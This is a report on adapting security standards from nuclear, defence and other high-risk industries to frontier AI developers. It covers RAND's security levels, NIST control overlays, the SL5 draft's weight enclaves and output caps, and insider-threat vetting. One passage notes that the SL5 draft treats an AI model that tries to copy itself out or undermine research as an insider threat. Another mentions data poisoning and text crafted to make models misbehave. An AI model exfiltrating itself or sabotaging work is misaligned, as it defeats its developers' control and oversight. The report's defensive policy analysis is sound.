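# Adapting security and safety standards from other high-risk industries to AI developers

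## What AI developers must protect and what a standard does

A security or safety standard is a set of requirements that companies in a hazardous or sensitive business follow to prevent theft, sabotage and accidents. Nuclear plants, defence contractors, chemical sites, power grids, payment networks and aircraft makers work under such standards. Some of these standards are law, and others began as rules that an industry wrote for itself. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published security policies of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) developers and found that they shared no such standard. The companies differed over how to assess a model's capabilities, when to tighten security, and which controls (individual safeguards) to adopt. Since 2022, researchers have searched the older industries for rules that AI companies could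 adapt.

The AI developers discussed here are mainly frontier developers, which build models at or near the most capable level of their time. A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its outputs. The weights hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

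### What a developer can lose

Weights attract the most attention because stealing them is so much cheaper than making them. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights has to pay for the computing power, the data and the know-how all over again. A thief needs only hardware to run the model and a description of the network's layout, which the weights themselves may reveal. At least one model that ranked among the most capable of its time had already leaked by then, and arguably two: RAND pointed to Meta and to the French company Mistral. (Where a developer publishes its weights on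 purpose, there is no longer anything to keep secret.)

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a developer owns. They take up terabytes, so a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to transfer a copy out, and few employees need to read the full file.

Training methods are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Someone who steals such methods skips years of that progress. But the methods are recorded in code, documents and chat messages and remembered by employees, who can give one away in a conversation or a conference talk. The experts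 consulted for the paper rated this kind of human risk as highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, including amateurs.

Developers often can't keep training data secret because they scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Sabotage is the greater worry, because an attacker can plant material in the training set (data poisoning) that makes the model learn a flaw nobody notices until later. Computing sites also face physical risks. An intruder can attach a device to a server or damage the machines, and a power or cooling failure can stop a training run.

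Developers must also protect the product itself. Customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which passes their requests to the model and returns its answers. A customer may misuse that access, a competitor may train an imitation on the answers, and the service may go down or give wrong results. The weights need protection in several settings at once, of which RAND counted five: training, research, the company's internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

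Some of these losses are security failures and others are reliability failures. Security is protection against an adversary, a person or group who wants to take or damage something and will look for the weakest way in. Reliability is correct operation despite faults such as a dead disk, a software bug or an engineer's mistake. Engineers can often use past records to estimate how frequently a component fails, but past attacks are a poorer guide to the next one because adversaries change their plans when defenders do.

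Reliability and security can conflict. Spare copies of the weights make a service more reliable, because the model survives the loss of a disk, but they also give a thief more places to look. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the routes to stolen data. The two aims can also overlap, as when an attacker exploits an access setting that somebody got wrong by mistake.

### The SL1 to SL5 scale

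RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, introduced most of the vocabulary that later proposals use. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and excludes tampering with a model, interruptions of service, and misuse by legitimate customers. A company could therefore reach the top of the report's security scale and still sell an unreliable product.

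The report first lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. A route was included if a real case of it was found, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

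The paper then defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and assigns each a security level (SL).

| Class of attacker | Scale of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
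| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 |

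An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, sabotages or leaks, whether willingly, under pressure or by mistake. RAND's scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up, though RAND noted that insiders are already among the biggest risks for a company at SL2. The definition of SL5 is also worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its class of attacker or most of that class's operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations its definition covers.

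RAND scored each attack route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the attacker's chance of success. For bribery, an amateur or an opportunistic professional scores 1, which means a chance of up to 20 per cent. A crime syndicate and a standard operation by a state agency both score 4 (60 to 80 per cent), and a top-priority state operation scores 5 (above 80 per cent). As a starting rule, RAND puts a safeguard at the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1 on the route it blocks. Measures against bribery therefore start at SL3, where an insider-threat programme first appears among the recommended measures. Reading data from signals that equipment gives off scores 1 for every class below the state agencies, so protection against it can wait until SL4.

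The 60 to 80 per cent is not the chance that a syndicate walks away with the weights. It is the chance that one operation succeeds in using bribery to get closer to them, against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A real theft usually takes several steps. If three steps each had a 70 per cent chance and did not depend on one another, the whole chain would succeed about one time in three. Repetition works in the attacker's favour: five independent attempts at 20 per cent each give about a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. (Both sums are illustrations, and real attempts are rarely independent.)

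The scores are open to question. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the report describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. Opinions varied little on ordinary digital intrusion but a great deal on physical intrusion, suppliers, human intelligence and what the two state classes can do, so agreement was weakest where protection costs most. By the published scores, nine routes are feasible for at least one of the state classes but for no class below them, though the report's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. The report considers an underestimate plausible because many state operations never become public.

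The scale is therefore useful as a common language and a rough guide to priorities. RAND wrote that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, has its own set of recommended controls, and the SL3 set already includes US government cybersecurity requirements for contractors. The later work on training methods builds on the scale with five "insight security levels", which add measures on top of those for weights. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it judged the weights the more likely target.

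### Ways to write a requirement

Turning a level of protection into an obligation means deciding how to word the obligation. Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, studied US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They sorted the regimes' requirements by how much each one leaves the company to decide.

A prescriptive standard specifies the measures to take, such as a fence around every site that holds dangerous chemicals. An outcome-based standard specifies the result, such as a secure perimeter, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The difference matters for a university that keeps such chemicals in one building on an open campus. Fencing the whole campus would make little sense, because good locks and access checks on that building would be enough to secure the chemicals.

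A risk-informed standard ties its requirements to the danger that each organisation faces or poses. For example, the US standards for chemical facilities applied only to sites that held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. Those sites had to meet 18 outcome-based requirements and submit a security plan for review. Like many regimes, this was a hybrid of different types of standard.

A prescriptive rule could require an AI developer to get two approvals before anyone copies the weights. An outcome-based rule could require that no single employee be able to remove them, and let the company choose how to ensure this. A risk-informed rule could apply either requirement only to models with dangerous capabilities. The SL scale mixes these approaches. Each level specifies a class of attacker to defeat, which is an outcome, and then suggests measures, though RAND placed its benchmarks closer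 to the prescriptive end.

Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and to check. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the US rules for contractors with classified information were easier to comply with because they were so detailed. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and a security expert warned that organisations complete the checklist and assume they are safe. Outcome-based rules suit varied sites and leave room for new methods, but the company needs staff who can assess risks and write a credible plan, and the regulator needs staff who can judge it. The two may also disagree in good faith about what is enough. Smaller US health care providers struggled with the risk assessments that their rules required. For AI, the choice depends partly on how quickly a list of measures would go out of date, and partly on whether any regulator could tell a good security plan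 from a bad one.

### The four parts of a compliance regime

However well someone words it, a standard is only text until somebody applies it. A compliance regime is the standard together with the body that runs it, the checks on compliance and the penalties. Mitch and colleagues found four parts in every regime they studied:

- a body with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime
- the security requirements themselves
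- verification, such as audits, inspections or compulsory reports
- enforcement, such as fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or public disclosure of failures

US nuclear power has all four. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which draws its authority from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, requires plant operators to put safeguards in place and to report events that could compromise security. It directs inspections towards operators with repeated or serious events, and an operator cannot run a plant without a licence from the Commission.

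A regime can fail because it lacks one part. The electricity industry's reliability body ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress did not give the body power to penalise such companies until 2005. The US Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place. The missing controls included multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

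Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach produces the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies actually became. Their findings are more useful for understanding what gets companies to comply than what stops attackers.

### Why researchers turned to other industries

The older regimes mostly assumed that companies would spend too little on security if left alone. When hackers or thieves could cause harm that falls mainly on outsiders, such as a toxic release near homes, the company has too little reason to prevent it because it would bear only part of the loss. In a connected system such as a power grid, one careless member can endanger the rest. Mitch and colleagues think competition creates a similar problem in AI, where a developer that slows down to improve security may fall behind one that does not. The opposing argument is that developers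 already want to protect their intellectual property, and that several have the money and skill to do it without the government's help. This argument is weakest for state attackers, because a company protecting its commercial interests has no obvious reason to pay for defences against a billion-dollar operation.

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, publicly called for case studies of "social-welfare-based standards", meaning public-interest rules for companies and products. Standards often take a long time to mature, and he hoped that people working on AI could learn in advance about problems that other industries had needed decades to solve. He asked for studies of failures, such as credit ratings that misjudged the risk of bonds, as well as successes. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024), published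 in June 2024, lists the results he had permission to share. The project had produced several dozen studies, including ones on nuclear safety and the Basel III banking rules. Karnofsky called them informative but had not yet written up his own conclusions, so the list does not establish which model suits AI.

In autumn 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, held workshops on how several industries had developed their standards. The resulting 2023 study made six findings and eleven recommendations. Its most distinctive point for AI is that an update may turn a system a regulator has already approved into a different one, so CSET wanted agencies to set up processes for retesting. The study also called for attention to risks that arise when AI systems depend on one another, practical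 help for small companies that must comply, outside bodies to accredit the certifiers, and regular checks on whether standards work. These lessons came from expert discussion of past cases, and nobody had tested them on AI developers.

The people behind these sources overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. RAND thanked Karnofsky for helping with its 2024 report, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the work of Mitch and colleagues, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

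Comparisons with other industries have led to four proposals. The first would extend to AI developers the cybersecurity controls that governments already impose on their own systems and contractors. The second would adopt the personnel rules that nuclear and defence organisations use against insiders, and the third would adopt their guards, barriers and protected buildings. The fourth would apply the reliability engineering used in aviation and industrial safety, which deals more with faults than with attackers. Supporters of any of these proposals still have to settle who would set and enforce the rules, and whether such rules have reduced harm elsewhere. They also have to show that AI is similar enough to these other fields for the lessons to apply. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing serious harm to society, whereas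 nuclear and electricity regulators could point to known dangers.

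## The case for extending existing government cybersecurity controls

Supporters of this approach argue for adding to a proven catalogue of controls rather than creating a new standard for AI developers. Someone trying to steal a model's weights may well start as other intruders do, with a stolen password or an unpatched server, and government catalogues already cover both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, gives a practical reason in *COSAiS Use Cases*, a web page about its AI work. Many organisations already apply NIST's controls and have routines for planning and checking them, so they could protect AI systems with the methods they use for other software.

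NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of government cybersecurity controls. RAND, a task force of security engineers and NIST have all drawn on it for AI, which makes it a convenient common base. Their use of it does not show whether its controls reduce theft.

### How the catalogue works

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sorts controls into 20 families. Some families are technical, such as access control, and others deal with staff, buildings, suppliers or recovery after a failure. Each control has a code, such as AC-3 for the third control in the access control family. AC-3(2) is an "enhancement", an optional addition that strengthens AC-3. The current edition, Revision 5, came out in 2020 after several years of work.

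No organisation has to apply the whole catalogue. NIST offers three security baselines (low, moderate and high), and an organisation picks one according to how much harm a breach would do. Every baseline includes basic account management. The moderate baseline adds automated tools for managing accounts, and only the high baseline adds monitoring for unusual account use. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, lists 370 controls in the high baseline, including enhancements.

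A control overlay adapts a baseline, or the catalogue itself, to a particular use. Its writers can add controls that the baseline omits, reword existing ones, attach guidance, and fill in blanks. Many controls have blanks, such as "organization-defined frequency", that let each organisation choose its own value, so two companies can satisfy the same control with very different protection. An overlay can set one value for a whole industry or leave the choice to each organisation.

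### One control, from general text to an assessor's checks

Nothing in the wording of the access enforcement control (AC-3) is specific to AI. CSF Tools' *AC-3*, a reference page, gives the text as "Enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources", in line with the organisation's access policies. Logical access means access through software rather than physical access to the machine. All three baselines include AC-3.

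RAND's separate list of controls for AI systems includes a counterpart specific to model weights, under which developers restrict access by role and privilege. RAND links this control to threats such as model theft and attacks through suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further by applying the enhancement for dual authorisation, AC-3(2), to the most sensitive models.

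| Version | What it requires | What it leaves to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General control, AC-3 | The system lets in only the people and programs that the access policy approves | Whom to approve |
| RAND's control for weights | Access to weights depends on role and privileges | Which roles get access, and how many people hold them |
| Dual authorisation in the SL5 draft, AC-3(2) | Two authorised people approve sensitive operations; for operations on weights, one of them must hold the highest internal clearance | The exact list of operations |

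The last row adds a control that ordinary baselines lack. In the list at myctrl.tools, the high baseline, which is the strictest general one, has nothing between AC-3 and AC-4, so a company could apply it and still let one person copy the weights.

NIST (2022) publishes a companion guide for assessors. *800-53a*, an online copy of the guide, describes the three methods assessors use: examine, interview and test. A worksheet from AT&T (2018), written for an older edition of the control catalogue, shows how an assessor checks AC-3, the access enforcement control. The assessor examines the access policy, procedures and system configuration settings, then records the documents, the people interviewed and the findings, with initials and a date.

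For model weights, an assessor might compare the written policy with the accounts that can actually read the files, ask an engineer how people get approval, and try to open the files from an account that lacks it. To check dual authorisation, the assessor could request a copy with only one approval and see whether it goes through. (These steps are an illustration, not part of any published worksheet.)

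A company can pass AC-3 even if its policy gives too many accounts access. If the policy approves 500 accounts and the system admits only those 500, the company passes, though 500 is probably far too many. Least privilege (AC-6) addresses this by limiting each account to the access it needs. In the outline of an AI overlay, NIST (2026) applies least privilege to AI agents and automated services as well as to people, and suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity. Neither control stops a thief who takes over an account with legitimate access.

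### What existing data-centre standards leave out

The most direct argument for adding to existing controls comes from *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The paper surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 auditing scheme, and examines where their assumptions fail in a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Its main finding is that these standards were not written for AI training, although many of their controls still apply.

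Conventional defences concentrate on data that enters or leaves the building, because a firewall can inspect it at the boundary. This focus is inadequate for a training cluster, where enormous volumes of data move between chips inside the building. The networks that link those chips often have no point at which to inspect or block traffic, and ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the speed.

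Management equipment is another weak spot. A server usually contains a small separate controller that lets administrators start, stop and update it remotely. An attacker who takes over the network connecting these controllers could spread through an entire cluster. The foundation recommends giving that network the strongest protection and isolating it from other networks. Buyers also have limited influence over the hardware's security because it comes from few suppliers.

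The gap most specific to AI concerns checkpoints. During a long training run, the developer regularly saves the model's current state so that the run can restart after a failure. Each of these checkpoints is also a portable copy of the model. The foundation found that existing standards do not adequately cover who may access checkpoints or how to detect tampering with them. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

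Responding to an attack is also different when every lost hour of computing is expensive, because security staff who suspect sabotage must decide whether to stop a run. Companies lack a shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint poisoning. The foundation calls for agreed definitions and prepared responses.

The study argues that without changes to existing controls, developers must either treat training clusters as ordinary data centres or improvise their own. It proposes an overlay on NIST's high baseline. The study covers only training in buildings with one owner and one tenant, so developers that rent part of a shared cloud or serve customers from many sites would face further gaps.

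### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out one level of the security scale in detail, adapting 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insider threats. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

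A security team can work through the 262 controls and an assessor can check them, but the set is not a compliance regime by itself. The number of controls is a poor measure of the set's strength, since one control might require a written policy and another a redesign of the network.

The timetable matters because SL3 seems to be within reach of developers that already take security seriously. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were working on parts of SL4 and others lagged well behind. This was her own estimate, as of May 2025. If it was roughly right, many of the 262 controls would extend existing work. But a company that completed every control would still be exposed to state intelligence agencies, the attackers many people in this field worry about most.

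### The SL5 Standard

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues addresses those attackers. It is version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted online in May. It comes from the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company decision-makers, chip providers, data-centre operators and national security leaders among the participants. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI by name, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

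The threat model uses RAND's strongest class of attacker, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The protected assets include the weights of models that a company has designated as needing SL5, along with research and software that would help an adversary build similar models. The draft also covers the data going into a model and the model's outputs.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft is meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get more value from using models internally than from selling access to them. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal a model or sabotage the work. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out or undermine research as an insider threat. Many defences against states would also help against such a model, but the first version contains no measures written specifically for it.

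The draft concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and training organisations. The goal is that developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and can put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. Companies would prepare the slow parts now and decide later whether to accept the full restrictions.

For chips, this planning has to begin early because makers must build in security features before a design goes to the factory. Under the draft, an AI accelerator (a specialised chip for training and running models) must be able to block the computer it is plugged into from reading its memory. It must also refuse unauthorised code and encrypt data sent to other chips. An attacker who controlled the host computer could then not read the weights. These requirements put some protection inside the chip, where the Foundation for American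 Innovation found no place for a conventional inspection device. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host's processor for some of these features, and commercial threat models excluded physical attacks.

The task force wrote the draft as an overlay. It reproduces each NIST control and NIST's commentary, then adds guidance and fills in some of the values NIST leaves blank. Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this format: high-security organisations already use SP 800-53, companies that follow it could adopt the additions more easily, and readers can see exactly what is new. The draft is only a partial overlay. A full version would build on Impact Level 6, a demanding set of US defence department requirements for cloud systems.

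### Enclaves for weights

All SL5 work takes place on a network with no connection to outside networks. Within it, a developer creates "weight enclaves", isolated areas for systems that need direct access to the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), running the model and studying its internal workings happen there. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that has passed testing and has a valid digital signature. Engineers cannot write and run code interactively inside it.

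The wider SL5 network allows more freedom: researchers can try out new code there, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments with limited privileges. The network can extend to several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, if each site meets the draft's requirements for secure buildings and staff. All traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose it.

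The rules for incoming data show a limit of the overlay method, which can require safeguards that current technology cannot fully provide. NIST's controls against malicious code rely on scanners being able to find at least some of it, and Thiergart and colleagues extend those controls to poisoned training data and to text designed to make a model misbehave. They require automated screening in a separate staging area before any outside data enters, with human review of anything flagged. But they concede that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

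### What a limit on outgoing data can do

The most distinctive measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. An intruder who defeats the software controls still cannot exceed it. Model weights are far larger than written answers, so a low limit can greatly slow theft while leaving enough bandwidth for useful work.

The time needed to copy a file out of a network is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, copying them out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

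Both speeds are illustrative. Thiergart and colleagues expect each organisation to set its own limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it faces.

A cap of 1 megabit a second would still let through about 31,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes a token. Developers can save capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only a summary of results. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that a protected model could send out a research plan for less capable models to carry out elsewhere.

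Stealing the weights in 185 days would require a thief to use the entire connection without anyone noticing. Monitoring should make that difficult, but the attacker in the threat model has years. Storing each weight in a quarter as many bits would cut the time to about 46 days, though it would reduce the model's quality somewhat. A thief could also take different parts from several enclaves at once if each held a copy. The cap therefore has to be low enough that a model would lose most of its value before a thief could copy all of it, or that security staff would almost certainly detect the theft first.

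A cap does little to protect small secrets. A 100-kilobyte file describing a training method would take less than a second to exfiltrate at the same speed. Thiergart points out that such a secret may be only a few lines of code. RAND identified 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights, and many of those insights also exist outside any enclave.

The cap also does not prevent someone from using the model without moving it. An insider could ask it for dangerous information and leave with the answer, and a competitor could train an imitation on enough of its ordinary outputs. Sabotage does not require outgoing bandwidth, because the attacker is trying to get something into the system. Because the draft allows large transfers on encrypted storage devices, a thief who cannot use the network may turn to a courier or an employee with access to those devices.

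The draft also excludes publicly accessible systems from its protected network. A developer that used a model internally at SL5 and also sold access to it would have to run the public copy outside that network, and an attacker would target that copy first.

### NIST's own AI overlays

NIST is also writing overlays for AI, but for a broader audience. The project began with a concept paper in August 2025 and covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, with examples such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The overlay for developers is due after those for predictive and generative AI.

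The NIST and SL5 Task Force overlays both use SC-7(10), which requires organisations to prevent data from being taken out of a system, but they apply it very differently. NIST concentrates on attackers who use the application to extract information about a model or its training data, and suggests that theft may matter less during training because ordinary IT measures can prevent it. That may be reasonable for a tool that sorts job applications, but it would be a poor assumption for a frontier developer, because checkpoints are complete copies of a very valuable model. Thiergart and colleagues use the same control to impose a hardware limit on everything leaving the enclave.

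NIST assumes that organisations have already applied the moderate baseline, though it asked for comments on that choice and plans to revisit it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the high baseline for training centres. Unlike the high baseline, the moderate one does not include monitoring user accounts for unusual behaviour, which could help expose an insider or a stolen password, so NIST's developer overlay would have to add it.

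NIST planned to publish drafts of the methodology and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June), and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, still listed the January outline as its newest text. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, RAND and the SL5 Task Force, which both adapted NIST's catalogue, offer frontier developers more detailed guidance than NIST does.

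### Paperwork, feasibility and slower research

A company may pass an assessment against a long catalogue of controls by writing a policy for each one and collecting signatures, without making its model weights much harder to steal. Supporters can reply that assessors are supposed to test systems as well as read documents, and that a hardware cap works regardless of the paperwork.

The current SL5 draft has only a partial answer. It would let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The record of self-certification among US defence contractors is a good reason to doubt that it does.

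SL5 may also be unreachable, and Thiergart herself has made much of this argument. In her 2025 talk, she called the task "really, really hard" and said that no specification could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely. She thought that the effort was probably about three years late, that companies lacked the time to move their supply chains to the United States, and that SL5 would require cooperation between industry and government. The 2026 draft raises further unresolved doubts about whether suitable chips will arrive in time and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough.

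She replies that incomplete protection still makes attacks more expensive and allows time to find better solutions. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. It would aim to protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers, and give the government and industry the option of full SL5 if it became strategically important. *Guy*, a profile of a task force member on the website of MATS, a research training programme, reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. A prototype could show whether people can work under these restrictions, but showing that the design would survive a billion-dollar attack would require a comparably serious test.

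Isolation also slows research, which matters to a company competing with others. Thiergart acknowledged that the strict separation of information used in government programmes would reduce productivity too much, that US security clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre. She also asked whether companies could still run models for users under SL5.

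The draft tries to limit the damage by applying the harshest rules only inside the weight enclaves and letting most research happen outside them. That seems sensible for work that needs only a model's outputs. It helps much less with research on the weights themselves, where every new program must be tested and signed before it can run.

Training across several sites is harder still. The computers must regularly exchange updates, and an update as large as the 2-terabyte model would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit a second. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that developers could carry updates between buildings once a day on encrypted drives. They also ask whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough to make the drives unnecessary, and say that new evidence could change the requirement.

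## The case for insider-threat rules from the nuclear and defence sectors

Even when a network is fully isolated, some employees have to work directly with the model's weights, and others write its training code. An employee who turns against the company already has an account, a badge and a good idea of what is worth taking. Nuclear operators and the US Defense Department have dealt with this problem for decades through rules on who gets access and how much any one person may do alone.

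The record of nuclear theft is the main argument for insider-threat rules. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The proportion will probably be lower in AI, since outsiders can copy model weights over a network without the physical access needed to steal plutonium. But RAND's high scores for bribery suggest that insiders are still a threat to AI developers.

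### Where the rules come from

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for power plants are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 73.55 requires each plant to run an insider mitigation programme, which combines personnel checks with cybersecurity and physical protection. Section 73.56 governs who may enter without an escort. Part 26 covers fitness for duty, meaning whether a worker is sober, rested and otherwise able to do the job safely. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to revise its regulations wholesale, so some details may change.

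The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program applies to people who handle nuclear weapons or help control their use. An official certifies each of them as reliable, partly on medical advice, and can suspend the certification if doubts arise.

Companies that hold classified information, known as cleared contractors, must appoint a senior official to run an insider-threat programme. They must also monitor activity on classified networks and train cleared employees to report warning signs. An AI developer with a classified contract already has these duties for the people and systems involved, but not for the rest of its business.

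Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, such as the anthrax bacterium, must assess whether each researcher is suitable before granting access, and keep assessing them afterwards. The government introduced these rules in 2012, after investigators had traced the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at an Army laboratory. Screening for loyalty to an enemy would have missed Ivins. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did not intend to kill anyone and mainly wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which he studied.

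### Checking people before and after they get access

Before a nuclear worker gets unescorted access to a plant, the operator verifies the person's identity, contacts past employers and checks credit and criminal records. It also asks others about the person's character and arranges a psychological assessment. An AI developer would keep the identity and employment checks, because a foreign agency could place a candidate under a false history. It would add questions about outside companies, foreign-government funding and ties to rival developers, which are more relevant to research theft than old debts are.

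Few employees need a check this thorough. A developer could reserve it for people who can copy or alter weights, administer the training clusters, manage accounts and encryption keys, or run security monitoring. The nuclear rules similarly require more frequent checks for some staff, including security managers and the administrators of a plant's computer networks. Everyone else at the developer could have an ordinary employment check.

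Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on background checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992.

In *NC3 Insider Threats*, a study of people who work with nuclear weapons and their command systems, Schouten (2019) reports that insiders who develop a motive on the job appear to be more common than those who join with a plan. Nuclear operators therefore repeat criminal and credit checks after hiring, at least every five years, or every three for the most sensitive jobs, and supervisors review workers annually. Workers must also report their own arrests and most court cases.

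Even three years may be too long between checks. Schouten cites a Defense Department study of American spies in which, in a third of cases, a life event in the previous six to eight months had triggered the spying. Motives also changed over time. In the study's 1980s group, 74 per cent spied for money alone, but between 1990 and 2007 only 7 per cent did, and 57 per cent acted out of divided loyalties. An employer can learn little about loyalty from a credit check. A developer would probably learn more by having staff in its critical group declare outside work, job offers and contacts with foreign officials, and update the declaration whenever something changed.

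Fitness-for-duty testing would need the most adaptation. Part 26 requires drug and alcohol tests before access, after certain accidents and when a worker's behaviour raises suspicion. It also requires enough random tests each year to equal half the covered workforce. To prevent mistakes from fatigue, it limits the working hours of key staff. A drunk reactor operator is an immediate danger, but a colleague can usually review a drunk researcher's code before it is used. A developer could skip random tests for researchers and apply the limits on hours to guards and to on-call engineers who can change access settings or stop a training run.

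The Personnel Reliability Program has also missed people in serious trouble. Schouten describes a 1991 paper on the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which held 1,700 nuclear weapons. The programme had certified just over a fifth of the 5,000 service members there. In one year, certified people committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. None of these was a theft, but the programme is partly meant to identify people who are becoming dangerous.

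### Getting colleagues to report

Nuclear plants and cleared contractors require workers to report worrying behaviour, because colleagues see each other every day and formal checks happen only at intervals. Bunn and Sagan describe how this failed in the case of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. None of them appears to have reported him, although the rules required it.

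Reports do not always reach someone who can act on them. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, had openly defended suicide bombers for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His superiors gave him good reviews, partly because removing an officer took so much work and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Two counterterrorism offices had information about his emails to a foreign extremist, and each thought the other was watching him. Companies that divide information among teams to limit what a thief can learn run a similar risk, because no one may have the full picture of a colleague.

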